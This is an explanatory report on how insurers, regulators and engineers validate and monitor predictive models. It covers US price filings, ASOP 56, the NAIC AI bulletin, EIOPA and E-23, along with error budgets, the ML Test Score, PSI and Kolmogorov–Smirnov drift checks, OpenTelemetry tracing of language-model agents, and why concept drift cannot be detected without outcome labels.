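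Reviewers can also ask for a rational explanation of why each variable should raise or lower claims costs, a form of conceptual soundness that a layperson can follow. While the paper was being drafted, the think tank R Street (2019) objected that regulators would be demanding proof of causation, and that "unprecedented information requests" risked disrupting a competitive market. The adopted paper says proving causation is "neither practical nor expected".

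Machine learning makes a filing harder to read because a model made of hundreds of trees has no short list of factors. The NAIC's checklist for such models calls for at least one plot per variable, showing its effect on the prediction, and a diagram of the first tree in each model. A state that wants to audit individual predictions can also ask for every tree or a table with every combination of characteristics. With 20 inputs of five levels each, that table would have about 95 trillion rows, so in practice the insurer would have to supply the trees. For some neural networks, the checklist relies on Shapley plots, which come from the same method as SHAP and share its weaknesses.

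Reviewers consider drift mainly when the insurer files. The NAIC suggests that they ask what controls measure how fast the model is becoming obsolete, and when the insurer plans to update and replace it. These are good questions, but the 2025 checklists include a description of future validation only among the information that reviewers "sometimes" need. Reviewers might reject a model they previously approved, for instance if later claims contradict it. A state might discover such a contradiction by examining the insurer, but it may well have to wait for the next filing.

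A state regulator has an advantage over a bank's validation team because it is outside the company and may have legal power to refuse the plan. Regulators are weaker on expertise, as many state insurance departments have no actuary of their own, so NAIC staff write technical reports for them. The staff don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model. Under the draft manual, they would work only on models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors operating in at least ten states, with some exceptions. They would accept no more than two initial reviews per state each month.

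### The actuary's duty under ASOP 56

The US actuarial profession has a standard on modelling, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 (ASOP 56), which took effect in October 2020. It applies to the individual actuary, whether or not a regulator sees the model. An actuary who builds, changes, uses or reviews a model should confirm that it reasonably serves its intended purpose and should understand its important limitations. The actuary should also evaluate model risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it, such as testing the model on data that the developers held back or having another professional review it.

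The standard sets no threshold for error and no timetable for review. Its strengths are that it covers models insurers don't file with regulators and gives a named person a reason to object. An actuary who fails to follow the standard can face professional discipline, though usually only after the harm has occurred.

Data scientists who aren't actuaries often build machine learning models, and ASOP 56 doesn't bind them. An actuary who relies on their work should make a reasonable attempt to understand it. That can mean reading the factors in a GLM, or reading someone else's test results if the model is a large neural network or a vendor's secret. The NAIC's checklists let reviewers ask how the modelling team considered ASOP 56, so a regulator can at least see the actuary's reasoning.

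### The newer rules on AI

Price filings leave out many of the models that insurers use to detect fraud or handle claims. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that each state can issue to its insurers. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems that covers an inventory of predictive models, assessment of drift and oversight of vendors. The bulletin doesn't require a regulator's approval before an insurer retrains a model. By late 2025, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to Respan (2026), an AI software vendor.

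Regulators have been developing a standard set of questions to check whether insurers follow their written programmes. The questions are divided into four exhibits, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that AI, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind them (Mondaq, *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*). Trade groups heavily criticised the plan (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Twelve states began trying out the questions in March 2026 (NAIC, 2026, *Meeting Summary Report*).

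Regulators renamed the tool during the pilot, and the revised version, the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, explicitly requests a model inventory and adds a question about how the insurer oversees third-party models. Regulators can also end their inquiry after the first exhibit, for example if the insurer uses only generalized linear models. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported in August that regulators were looking at performance monitoring and change histories and planned to consider a final version at the NAIC's fall meeting. In November, California's insurance department separately asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

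The change histories could matter more than the written policies. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. According to the minutes from the NAIC (2026), Imsirovic considers a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any changes. Better evidence would be a case where the insurer limited a drifting model's use, or where a person stopped the process. Imsirovic also recommended deciding in advance which changes to a model or its data should trigger revalidation. Most insurers' answers about governance had come in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation.

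Vendors are a further problem because their updates can change a model without any action by the insurer. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2025) describes a draft framework, released by an NAIC working group in late 2025, under which vendors of data and models would register with state insurance departments. Regulators would then know who supplies the models, but Respan notes that the insurer would still be responsible for them.

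In Europe, EIOPA published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, without adding new requirements. It mainly covers systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. These include systems for pricing motor insurance, but not those for pricing individuals' life and health insurance, which the Act classes as high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls to the risk, keep records, provide human oversight and maintain accuracy over a system's life. It doesn't set a retraining schedule or limit how much a model may change.

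Canada has instead extended E-23, its general model-risk rule, to insurers. The 2017 version applied only to deposit-taking institutions such as banks.

### Retraining the claims-cost model every month

| Regime | What the insurer needs for each refit | Time for outside review | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II, if the model feeds the capital calculation | A decision on whether the change is minor or major; approval if it is major | Up to six months for a major change | Discourages drift and large or accumulating changes |
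| US price filing | A new filing if the refit changes premiums | Often 30 days where state law sets a limit | Discourages retraining; does little about drift between filings |
| ASOP 56 | An actuary's judgment that the model still suits its purpose | None | Discourages drift; leaves retraining to judgment |
| NAIC bulletin | Documentation and oversight under the insurer's AI programme | None before use | Discourages drift; permits retraining |
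| EIOPA's opinion | Records, oversight and continued accuracy, in proportion to risk | None before use | Discourages drift; permits retraining |
| Canada's E-23 | Internal review, under the insurer's own criteria for material changes | No fixed period | Discourages drift; may slow retraining |

More than one row can apply to the same refit. A US insurer might have to file new prices, satisfy its actuary and record the refit in its AI programme.

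The delay is clearest in a price filing. Suppose the insurer finishes a refit on 1 February and files it the same day in a state with a 30-day limit. The state has until 3 March to respond, and by then the next refit is ready. If the state raises objections, the NAIC's staff aim to review each set of answers within 30 days, and they reserve time for two rounds. If they use all of that time, the process would take about three months, not counting the days the insurer spends writing its answers, and the insurer would have produced three newer models by then.

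The number of filings would be a problem even if every review went smoothly. An insurer that refit one model every month in 20 states would make 240 filings a year. If each refit counted as an initial review, this insurer alone would use half of the reviews a state is allowed each month from the NAIC's staff.

The insurer might also gain less from monthly retraining than it expects. Accident victims can take months to claim, and injury cases can take years to settle. Actuaries therefore scale up recent claims to estimate their final cost, an adjustment called loss development. The newest month of data consists largely of such estimates, so monthly retraining can pick up errors in the adjustment as well as real changes in driving or repair costs.

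Where the rules let an insurer refit a model without filing the change, the insurer still has to decide which refits need review. Solvency II's accumulation rule requires it to compare the latest version with the one supervisors last approved, as well as with last month's. This is a sensible protection against gradual movement away from the approved model. The NAIC's bulletin has no comparable rule, so an insurer could check each month's small change and never notice how far the model had moved over a year.

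### What policyholders gain from a frozen price

Supporters of price filing can reply that the freeze is deliberate, because it lets a regulator work out what any driver should pay and check a complaint against the filed manual. Two identical drivers who buy the same policy a month apart also pay the same price. If the insurer retrained its model monthly without filing, the regulator would need the exact version in use on the day of the sale to check a complaint.

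Filing also lets regulators see whose premiums a new model would raise before anyone pays more. In a sample form in the NAIC's white paper, a family's $550 premium would rise by 30%, or $165, but the insurer caps the increase at 15%, or $82.50. The regulator can then ask what caused the rise and whether the cap is fair to other customers.

Frequent retraining would also change some prices in response to random variation in claims. A group of drivers that averages 100 claims a year could easily have 85 one year and 115 the next without any change in how they drive. Changing the price after each swing would be harder to justify than keeping it stable.

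These benefits are substantial, and the freeze does little harm when inflation is general. If repairs become 10% more expensive for every car, the insurer can file a higher base rate and leave the factors alone. But if repair costs rise only for electric cars, a higher base rate would overcharge owners of petrol cars and still undercharge owners of electric ones. The filed price would be stable and easy to review, but increasingly unfair to owners of petrol cars.

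An insurer could keep its filed prices while retraining its model every month for comparison only. Staff would track the gap between the filed factors and the latest ones, and file again when the gap passed a preset limit. The insurer would regularly check for drift, and the regulator would still review every price change. States could ask for this now under the NAIC's existing question about controls on obsolescence.

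## How software monitoring was adapted to machine learning

An insurer can monitor its model by comparing its filed prices with those from a monthly refit, but monthly checks are far too slow for an online service. Software engineers check their services minute by minute, and over roughly the past decade they have adapted those checks to machine learning, and more recently to language models and agents.

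### Service-level objectives and error budgets

Engineers who run an online service decide in advance how reliable it needs to be. They measure reliability as the percentage of events that are good, such as requests that succeed. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that percentage, and the error budget is 100% minus the target. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 3,000 errors. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

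Google's engineers consider 100% reliability the wrong target. Change is the main cause of outages, so a team that was allowed no errors could never update its service. An error budget lets the team take some risks while errors are few, and gives it an agreed reason to put repairs first when the budget runs low. Google also wants each target to have an owner with the authority to make that trade-off, so that someone can act when the target is missed.

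An error budget only works if the monitoring software can classify each request as good or bad. In Google's main example, a mobile game, the software uses the status code that a web server attaches to each response. Codes in the 500s count as failures, and all others count as successes. If the bank ran its loan model behind a similar service, the service would return only success codes after the income supplier switched to yearly figures, and the bank could approve thousands of bad loans without using any of its error budget.

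Google does suggest that engineers measure correctness by feeding in test data with known right outputs, or by recomputing a sample of outputs with a separate method, if "creating such a system is both possible and practical". For the loan model, they could store 100 old applications with the probabilities that the approved model gave them, and rerun those applications every hour. A change in the probabilities would reveal broken code or the wrong version of the model. But the supplier's switch wouldn't affect the stored applications, so the test would still pass. It would also keep passing for years as the model went out of date.

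### The 2015 diagnosis

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work of maintaining software that was built quickly. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues applied the idea to the systems they worked on at Google. They argued that machine learning has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that come from its dependence on data. Reviewing the code doesn't reveal these extra problems.

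Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Programmers normally divide software into parts so that they can change one without disturbing the rest, but in a fitted model the weight on each input depends on the other inputs. Suppose the bank removes existing debt from the loan formula and refits it. People with heavy debts also tend to miss payments, so the weight on missed payments grows to compensate. Predictions then change even for applicants who have no debt.

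Taken literally, the principle is too strong, since an input that has little to do with the others can change without affecting their weights much. But in practice, engineers have to retest the whole model to find out which changes are harmless.

Sculley and colleagues also warned that when a model uses data from other teams or companies, even an improvement to that data can cause harm. Suppose a bank fitted its model to incomes that its supplier had always understated by a fifth. An applicant who earns $2,500 a month appears as $2,000, but this doesn't distort the risk estimate because the model was fitted to records with the same error. If the supplier corrects the error, the applicant appears as $2,500. In the old records, that figure belonged to people who earned $3,125, so the model now underestimates the risk. A compiler can list the code that a program depends on, but few tools did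 the same for data.

One remedy is to use a frozen copy of the outside data until someone has checked the new version. But the frozen copy can go stale, and someone has to maintain it.

Sculley and colleagues concluded that tests before release weren't enough in a changing world, and that teams also had to watch live behaviour. They suggested comparing the distribution of predictions with the distribution of outcomes. A useless model that gives everyone the average risk would pass this check, but a sudden gap between the two is still a good sign that something has changed. They also recommended limits on a system's actions. If the bank normally approves 60% of applications, an 80% limit on approvals could halt lending within hours of the supplier's switch, even if nobody knew the right probability for any applicant.

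The paper diagnoses problems from experience at one company and doesn't count how often each occurs, so a bank can't use it to decide which to worry about most. Its main mechanisms are easy to verify on almost any model, which probably explains why it has lasted.

### The ML Test Score

In 2017, *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, turned this kind of advice into a checklist. It compared training a model to compilation, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. In machine learning the source is both code and data, so the data needs tests too, and the finished model needs monitoring and a way to roll it back.

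The checklist has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for model development, 4 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1, which under the rubric means the system may have serious gaps in reliability. A score above 3 indicates testing strong enough for critical systems.

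Because a team's score is its lowest total, excellent data tests can't make up for poor monitoring, and the team can do a lot of useful work without raising its score.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team found a thousand-line file of untested code that created its model's inputs. Another realised it could not tell if its global service was making poor predictions in a single country. Several teams had assumed that a larger team supplying their data, or running the service around their model, would notice any problem. But the larger team might have different requirements, or the smaller system's errors might not show up in the larger team's overall figures.

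These interviews show that the checklist can expose missing checks, even at a company with a strong testing culture. Breck and colleagues compared the scores with their general impressions of Google's systems but didn't report a comparison with later incidents, so the interviews don't show that teams with high scores have fewer failures.

### Checks on incoming data

Several of the 28 tests apply to a model's inputs, which are easier to check than its predictions. Engineers write down what they expect of each input in a schema, such as that an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. Software then compares new data with the schema and raises an alert when they differ too much.

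Simple limits can miss a serious error. Suppose the bank's schema allows monthly incomes of up to $50,000 to accommodate high earners. After the supplier switches from monthly to annual figures, a typical applicant who earns $2,500 a month is recorded as earning $30,000 a month, which is within the limit. A check on the whole distribution would catch the error the same day, because the median income would have risen twelvefold.

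Another test checks for training/serving skew, a difference between the data used in training and the data the live model receives. Skew often arises because two separate programs calculate the same input. The bank's analysts might count missed payments from a database of monthly statements, while the website uses faster code that also counts payments made a few days late as missed. To detect skew, engineers log the value the live model received and compare it with the value the training program calculates for the same application. The two should be identical. Breck and colleagues called this test perhaps the most important of their tests. Skew had caused problems for many teams at Google, yet few had implemented the test, partly because it was difficult.

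An automated system should check a retrained model before it goes live. Breck and colleagues recommended tight limits on how much worse it may be than the previous version, to catch a sudden drop. A model could still get slightly worse at each retraining. For example, a rule that allows the AUC to fall by 0.005 each time would permit a loss of 0.05 over ten retrainings. Breck and colleagues therefore also recommended a looser limit on the model's performance on a validation set. Solvency II's rule on accumulating minor changes also protects against this kind of gradual change.

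### Shadow and canary releases

In a shadow release, the new model receives a copy of every live request, but only the old model's outputs affect customers. The bank might run a retrained loan model this way for a month and find that the new model would have decided 300 of 10,000 applications differently from the old one. Reviewers can examine those 300 before the new model affects any customer.

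The comparison shows where the models disagree but not which of them is right, and later outcomes resolve only some of the disagreements. If the old model approves an applicant whom the new one would reject, the bank eventually learns whether that borrower defaults. It can't learn this about an applicant whom only the new model would approve, because the bank follows the old model and makes no loan.

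A canary release goes further by giving the new version a small share of real traffic and acting on its decisions. At Google, canaries often caught models that wouldn't run. For example, a model trained with newer code than the live servers have may fail to load. Breck and colleagues found that teams often used canaries, mostly where their release software already made it easy. One team without such software had tried a canary once and found it so painful that they vowed never to do it again.

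Canaries are much worse at detecting bad predictions when outcomes are rare and slow to arrive. Suppose the new loan model handles 500 loans and the bank expects 4% of them, or 20, to default. By chance alone, the count could easily be anywhere from about 12 to 28. If the new model is worse and the true default rate is 5%, the expected count is 25, which is well within that range. After waiting a year for the outcomes, the bank still couldn't tell whether the new model is worse.

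### Drift alarms and the population stability index

A drift alarm compares recent data with data from a reference period, often the period used to build the model. In lending, the usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores or an input into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of cases in band i during the reference period, aᵢ is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

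Suppose the bank sorts past applicants by predicted risk and sets five bands that each contain 20% of them. This month, the bands contain 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25% of applicants, from the lowest risk to the highest.

| Band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0144 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.0021 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0019 |
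| Highest risk | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0112 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0296 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a shift worth investigating, and anything above 0.25 means a major shift. This month's 0.03 would count as little change. Shares of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% would give a PSI of about 0.14, which is worth investigating. If the supplier's switch put 96% of applicants in the lowest band and 1% in each of the others, the PSI would be about 3.5, far above the threshold for a major shift.

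The thresholds are rules of thumb from credit scoring, where lenders use them to judge whether a scoring formula still suits the people who apply. They don't come from a statistical test, and they take no account of sample size. If nothing has changed, random variation alone produces an average PSI of roughly

(B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M)

where B is the number of bands and N and M are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With five bands and 50 applicants in each period, that is 0.16, so a small lender would get false alarms regularly. With 10,000 applicants in each period it is 0.0008, and a PSI of 0.03 is then almost certainly a real change.

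The thresholds also don't account for what a change would cost. Suppose borrowers in the five bands default at rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9%. The average default rate is 4% with equal shares and 4.46% with this month's shares, so expected defaults rise by more than a tenth without triggering an alarm. A bank could reasonably set its own threshold by working out how large a shift it can afford.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is an alternative that takes account of sample size. It measures the largest gap between the two periods in the share of cases at or below any given score. In this month's data, 40% of past applicants were in the two lowest bands but only 33% of current ones are, a gap of 7 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each period, a gap of more than about 6 points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the test would detect a change. With 500 in each period, the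 limit is about 8.6 points, so the test would not detect a change.

This test has the opposite weakness. With a million applicants in each period, the limit falls to about 0.2 points, so almost any real change raises an alarm, even when it doesn't matter. A statistical test can show that the data have changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is large enough to act on. Both measures also miss pure concept drift, which leaves the inputs and scores unchanged.

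### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A drift alarm doesn't show whether predictions have become worse. When outcomes take months to arrive, teams sometimes estimate accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities, a method called confidence-based performance estimation.

Suppose a fraud model flags any payment with a fraud probability above 50%. It assigns probabilities of 90, 60, 20 and 10% to four payments, so it flags the first two. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the four decisions have a 90, 60, 80 and 90% chance of being right. The estimated accuracy is the average of these, 80%. If the next four probabilities are 70, 60, 40 and 30%, the estimate falls to 65%, possibly weeks before customers dispute any payments.

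The method can detect harm when the mix of cases shifts towards ones that are harder to predict. But it depends on the model's probabilities still being calibrated, and many faults disturb that calibration. After the income supplier's switch, the loan model would predict a tiny risk of default for nearly everyone. The method would treat those predictions as almost certain to be right, so its estimate of accuracy would rise towards 100% even though the model had become useless.

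A team can check such estimates by having people label a sample of recent cases, as Breck and colleagues suggest. This works well for judging whether a payment looks fraudulent or a photograph shows a dog, but not for loan defaults, because nobody can tell by looking at a new loan whether the borrower will default.

### Tracing language-model calls in 2025 and 2026

Input checks, staged releases and drift alarms are now standard for models that produce a score, and the major cloud platforms offer many of them as built-in features. Newer work concerns language models and agents, which can take many steps to produce one result.

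Suppose the bank has an agent that fetches an applicant's bank statement, asks a language model to find the monthly income and passes the figure to the loan model. Engineers can capture this as a trace made up of spans, each a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry has been defining shared names for the contents of each span, called semantic conventions, so that traces from different companies can be compared.

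OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations such as invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. Under these conventions, the trace of one application would look roughly like this:

| Step | In the trace by default, if available | In the trace only if the bank opts in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | Agent's name and version, time taken, type of any error | The agent's instructions |
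| The agent fetches the statement with a tool | Time taken, type of any error | The details the agent passed to the tool |
| The language model reads the statement | Model requested, model that responded, amount of text in and out | The statement and the income figure |

The trace includes both the model the bank requested and the model that responded, which can help identify a vendor's update. But if the language model reads a $2,500 salary as $25,000, the default trace shows only a normal call that finished on time, and an engineer would need the text of the input and output to find the error.

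There are good reasons to leave prompts out of traces. In *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, a software developer's guide, Holloran (2026) points out that prompts contain personal information and can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems. The company that stores the traces may also have looser access controls than the bank's own database. The bank could address this by storing the records itself. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes how companies can send full records of its Microsoft 365 tools, including prompts and document references, to a system they control.

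Companies can use the same name for different measurements. Language-model companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and charge less for text already in a temporary store called a cache. As Holloran explains, OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached text, but Anthropic's doesn't. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens with 9,000 in the cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 input tokens and Anthropic would report 1,000. An engineer who plotted both numbers on the same chart would wrongly think that Anthropic's model had processed a tenth as much text.

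The conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post from the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate project in June 2026 and that the project had made no official release by late August. In early December OpenTelemetry still labelled them "Development", which means the names can change and break a team's dashboards.

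Vendors have started to use the conventions anyway. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta in October that records each model call and tool use. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export, including scores and user feedback, in OpenTelemetry's general data format. Supporting a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results.

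### What monitoring adds to periodic validation

Continuous monitoring detects problems much faster than a scheduled review. Suppose the income supplier switches to yearly figures in March, and the bank's next validation is in October. A daily check on the income distribution would raise an alarm within a day of the switch. Without it, the bank might notice only when an unusual number of borrowers missed their first instalments.

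A log of every application's inputs, prediction and model version would also let the bank's staff find the applicants whom the model scored with the wrong figures and score them again. They could then see which loans the bank should have refused, and contact anyone it had wrongly turned away. A validator who tests the model in October can show that it handles yearly figures badly, but can't reconstruct those decisions without the log.

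The same records help with diagnosis. A rise in the PSI of the scores shows only that something has changed. Staff can then calculate the PSI of each input, find that income has shifted while debt and missed payments have not, and follow the income figures back to the supplier's new file. Finding the cause is harder when a system has many interacting parts. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on failed runs by groups of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

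Ren and colleagues propose testing observability by asking whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't specify all the information needed to do this in finance. For example, they have no field for the date to which an input applies, so a reviewer might not be able to tell whether the agent used last month's income or last year's.

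Even complete records don't show whether an answer is wrong unless someone has defined what makes an answer wrong. For the loan model, the bank has to do this for groups of borrowers, for instance by deciding that a predicted default rate of 5% is acceptable if the actual rate is between 4 and 6%. For the language model that reads bank statements, someone has to decide whether a lodger's rent or a one-off gift counts as income.

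OpenTelemetry's conventions include a standard place to record an evaluator's score for an answer, but as Wang notes, OpenTelemetry doesn't do the evaluation. Validators are well placed to define how answers should be evaluated, since they already have to decide what a model is for and how much error its users can tolerate. If they don't, engineers will probably monitor what is easy to measure, such as response times and token counts.

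## What monitoring can and cannot show when the world changes

A bank can log every application, check its inputs daily and define errors precisely, yet still miss a change that doubles its losses. Some changes don't affect anything the bank can measure on the day. The bank would need outcomes to detect them, but it learns those late, and never learns them for applicants it rejects. Better software won't remove these limits, because they follow from probability theory and arithmetic.

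### A doubling that the drift alarm misses

In the earlier example, five score bands each held 20% of applicants, with default rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9%. Suppose mortgage rates rise and every default rate doubles. The same kinds of people apply, with the same incomes, debts and payment histories, so the model gives them the same scores.

| Band | Share of applicants, before and after | Default rate before | Default rate after |
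|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Second | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Third | 20% | 3% | 6% |
| Fourth | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Highest risk | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 4% | 8% |

The PSI compares shares of applicants, and the shares haven't changed, so it is exactly zero for the scores and for every input. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is zero too.

The AUC does use outcomes, but it would not reveal the problem either. It rises from about 0.698 to 0.707 (counting pairs of borrowers in the same band as half), because the bands keep their order and the riskiest band now holds a slightly smaller share of the borrowers who repay (17.8%, down from 19.0%). A bank that tracked only PSI and AUC would conclude that its model was stable and had perhaps improved, even though defaults on 10,000 loans had risen from 400 to 800.

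Of these checks, only calibration against outcomes detects the change, because it compares the predicted level of risk with the level that occurred. Estimating accuracy from the model's own probabilities doesn't reveal it. Every predicted risk is far below 50%, so the model in effect predicts that everyone will repay, and the estimated accuracy stays at 96% after the change while the true accuracy falls to 92%.

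*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reproduced this blind spot on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club by flipping up to a quarter of the recorded outcomes and leaving the inputs unchanged. The four monitors' readings did not change, and could not have, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. The test therefore confirms that the software works as intended but adds little to the argument above.

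### What unlabelled data can't settle

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the blind spot is general. Suppose an analyst perfectly knows the old relation between inputs and outcomes and the new mix of inputs, but the new cases are unlabelled, meaning their outcomes are unknown. The analyst can work out a model's accuracy on those cases only if some further assumption determines the new relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X).

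The same change in borrowers' records can imply very different default rates, depending on what is assumed to have stayed the same. Suppose 10% of past borrowers defaulted. Of those who defaulted, 80% had a recent missed payment on file, against 20% of those who repaid, so 26% of all borrowers had one. Among this year's borrowers, the figure is 32%. If this is input drift, and a borrower with a given history is as risky as before, the expected default rate is 11.7%. If instead defaulters and repayers are each as likely as before to have a missed payment, and there are just more defaulters, the default rate is 20%. Statisticians call this second case label shift.

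Both explanations fit the bank's data exactly. A rule that flags everyone with a missed payment would be right 76% of the time under input drift and 80% under label shift. Garg and colleagues give a more abstract example in which any method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a situation in which the only uncertainty is how the new cases are labelled, so no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data can resolve it.

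*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) had already proved related limits on training a model for new conditions. Even if the bank knew that P(Y | X) had not changed, a model trained on old outcomes might not work on new applicants. A guarantee also requires that the old and new inputs be similar, and that some model of the kind the bank is fitting do well on both. A common remedy for input drift is to give more weight to past borrowers who resemble the new applicants. The paper gives pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where this reweighting greatly improves the model in one and badly damages it in the other.

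Label-free estimates of a model's accuracy can still be useful. Garg and colleagues' method uses labelled old data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and a bank can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether it faces one of them.

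Pure concept drift may be rare, because the inputs often change too. A recession, for example, changes who applies for loans as well as who repays them, so a drift alarm may go off for a related reason. But the size of the alarm can be a poor guide to the size of the problem. Solozobov also ran the monitors on the unaltered Lending Club data, using a model fitted to 2008 loans. The PSI of the scores was 1.03 in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, and 0.82 in 2017, when 27% did. The default rate doesn't measure the model's error, but a risk manager would be unlikely to guess from the two PSI values that the default rate was higher in 2017. The combined alert was "critical" every year from 2011 to 2018, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide when to act.

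Monitors can also miss input drift if they reduce each case to a single number. Suppose students stop applying to the bank and pensioners with the same spread of scores replace them. The PSI of the scores stays at zero, and only a check on the individual inputs would reveal the change. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) proved a version of this in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, for a family of tests that accumulate evidence, case by case, that new data no longer resemble the old. In one demonstration, images of handwritten letters replaced images of digits, and the test did not detect the change because the letters were chosen so that their scores matched those of the digits.

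Such blindness can be harmless. In an earlier simulation, *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) moved the average input from 0 to 20 and the average outcome from 0 to 10. The test raised no alarm because the relation between input and outcome stayed the same, and the predictions remained valid. When both averages moved from 0 to only 2, which broke the relation, the accumulated evidence of a change exceeded 10^255. Because this test used outcomes, it could detect a change in the relation, which the PSI cannot, but it missed a large shift in the inputs, which the PSI is designed to detect.

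### Waiting a year for an answer

If the bank can detect concept drift only from outcomes, it has to wait for them, which takes a year for twelve-month defaults. Solozobov puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

The wait is shorter if the change affects existing borrowers too. Suppose 4% of loans normally default within twelve months, spread evenly over the year, and the default rate doubles for everyone on 1 January. Loans that reach twelve months at the end of March have spent a quarter of their year under the new conditions, so about 5% of them default. But older loans won't show a change that affects only new applicants, such as a website starting to teach people how to describe their income in the way the model favours.

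The bank also needs enough outcomes to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose it expects a default rate of p₀ and wants to detect a rise to p₁. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of loans it needs is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

To distinguish a 3% default rate from an expected 2%, the bank needs about 1,400 loans that are at least twelve months old. It would expect 28 of them to default and would raise an alert at about 37. A lender that grants 1,400 loans a week can run this test after a year and a week. One that grants 100 a month needs more than two years: fourteen months to grant the loans and another twelve for the last of them to reach that age.

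Large changes are much easier to detect. The bank needs only about 190 matured loans to detect a doubling from 4% to 8%. Changes in the rate of rare events are harder to detect, and telling a rate of 0.3% from 0.2% takes about 14,300 cases. The same sample sizes apply to any group the bank wants to check separately. If students are 5% of borrowers, the bank needs 28,000 matured loans to have 1,400 from students.

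Identifying the kind of drift takes even more data. One approach, described in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, is to group people by outcome and test whether the inputs have changed within each group. This requires enough labelled cases of each outcome, and those 1,400 loans might include only 40 defaulters.

Outcomes that arrive late can also be out of date. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time a change takes to complete. With a twelve-month delay, a change spread over four years has a ratio of 0.25, and the conditions that produced the outcomes still largely hold when the outcomes arrive. If the change takes six months, the ratio is 2 and those conditions have gone by then, so a bank that uses the outcomes to correct its model may be adjusting it to last year's economy.

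*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier whose precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No monitor that worked without outcome labels gave a reliable signal. An alarm that used those labels went off several steps late when they took a week to arrive, and never went off when they took a month. The simulation covered only about 34 days, so the alarm had almost no data to work with in the one-month case. The set-up is artificial, but a bank has the same problem when drift happens faster than outcomes arrive.

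### Applicants who never get a loan

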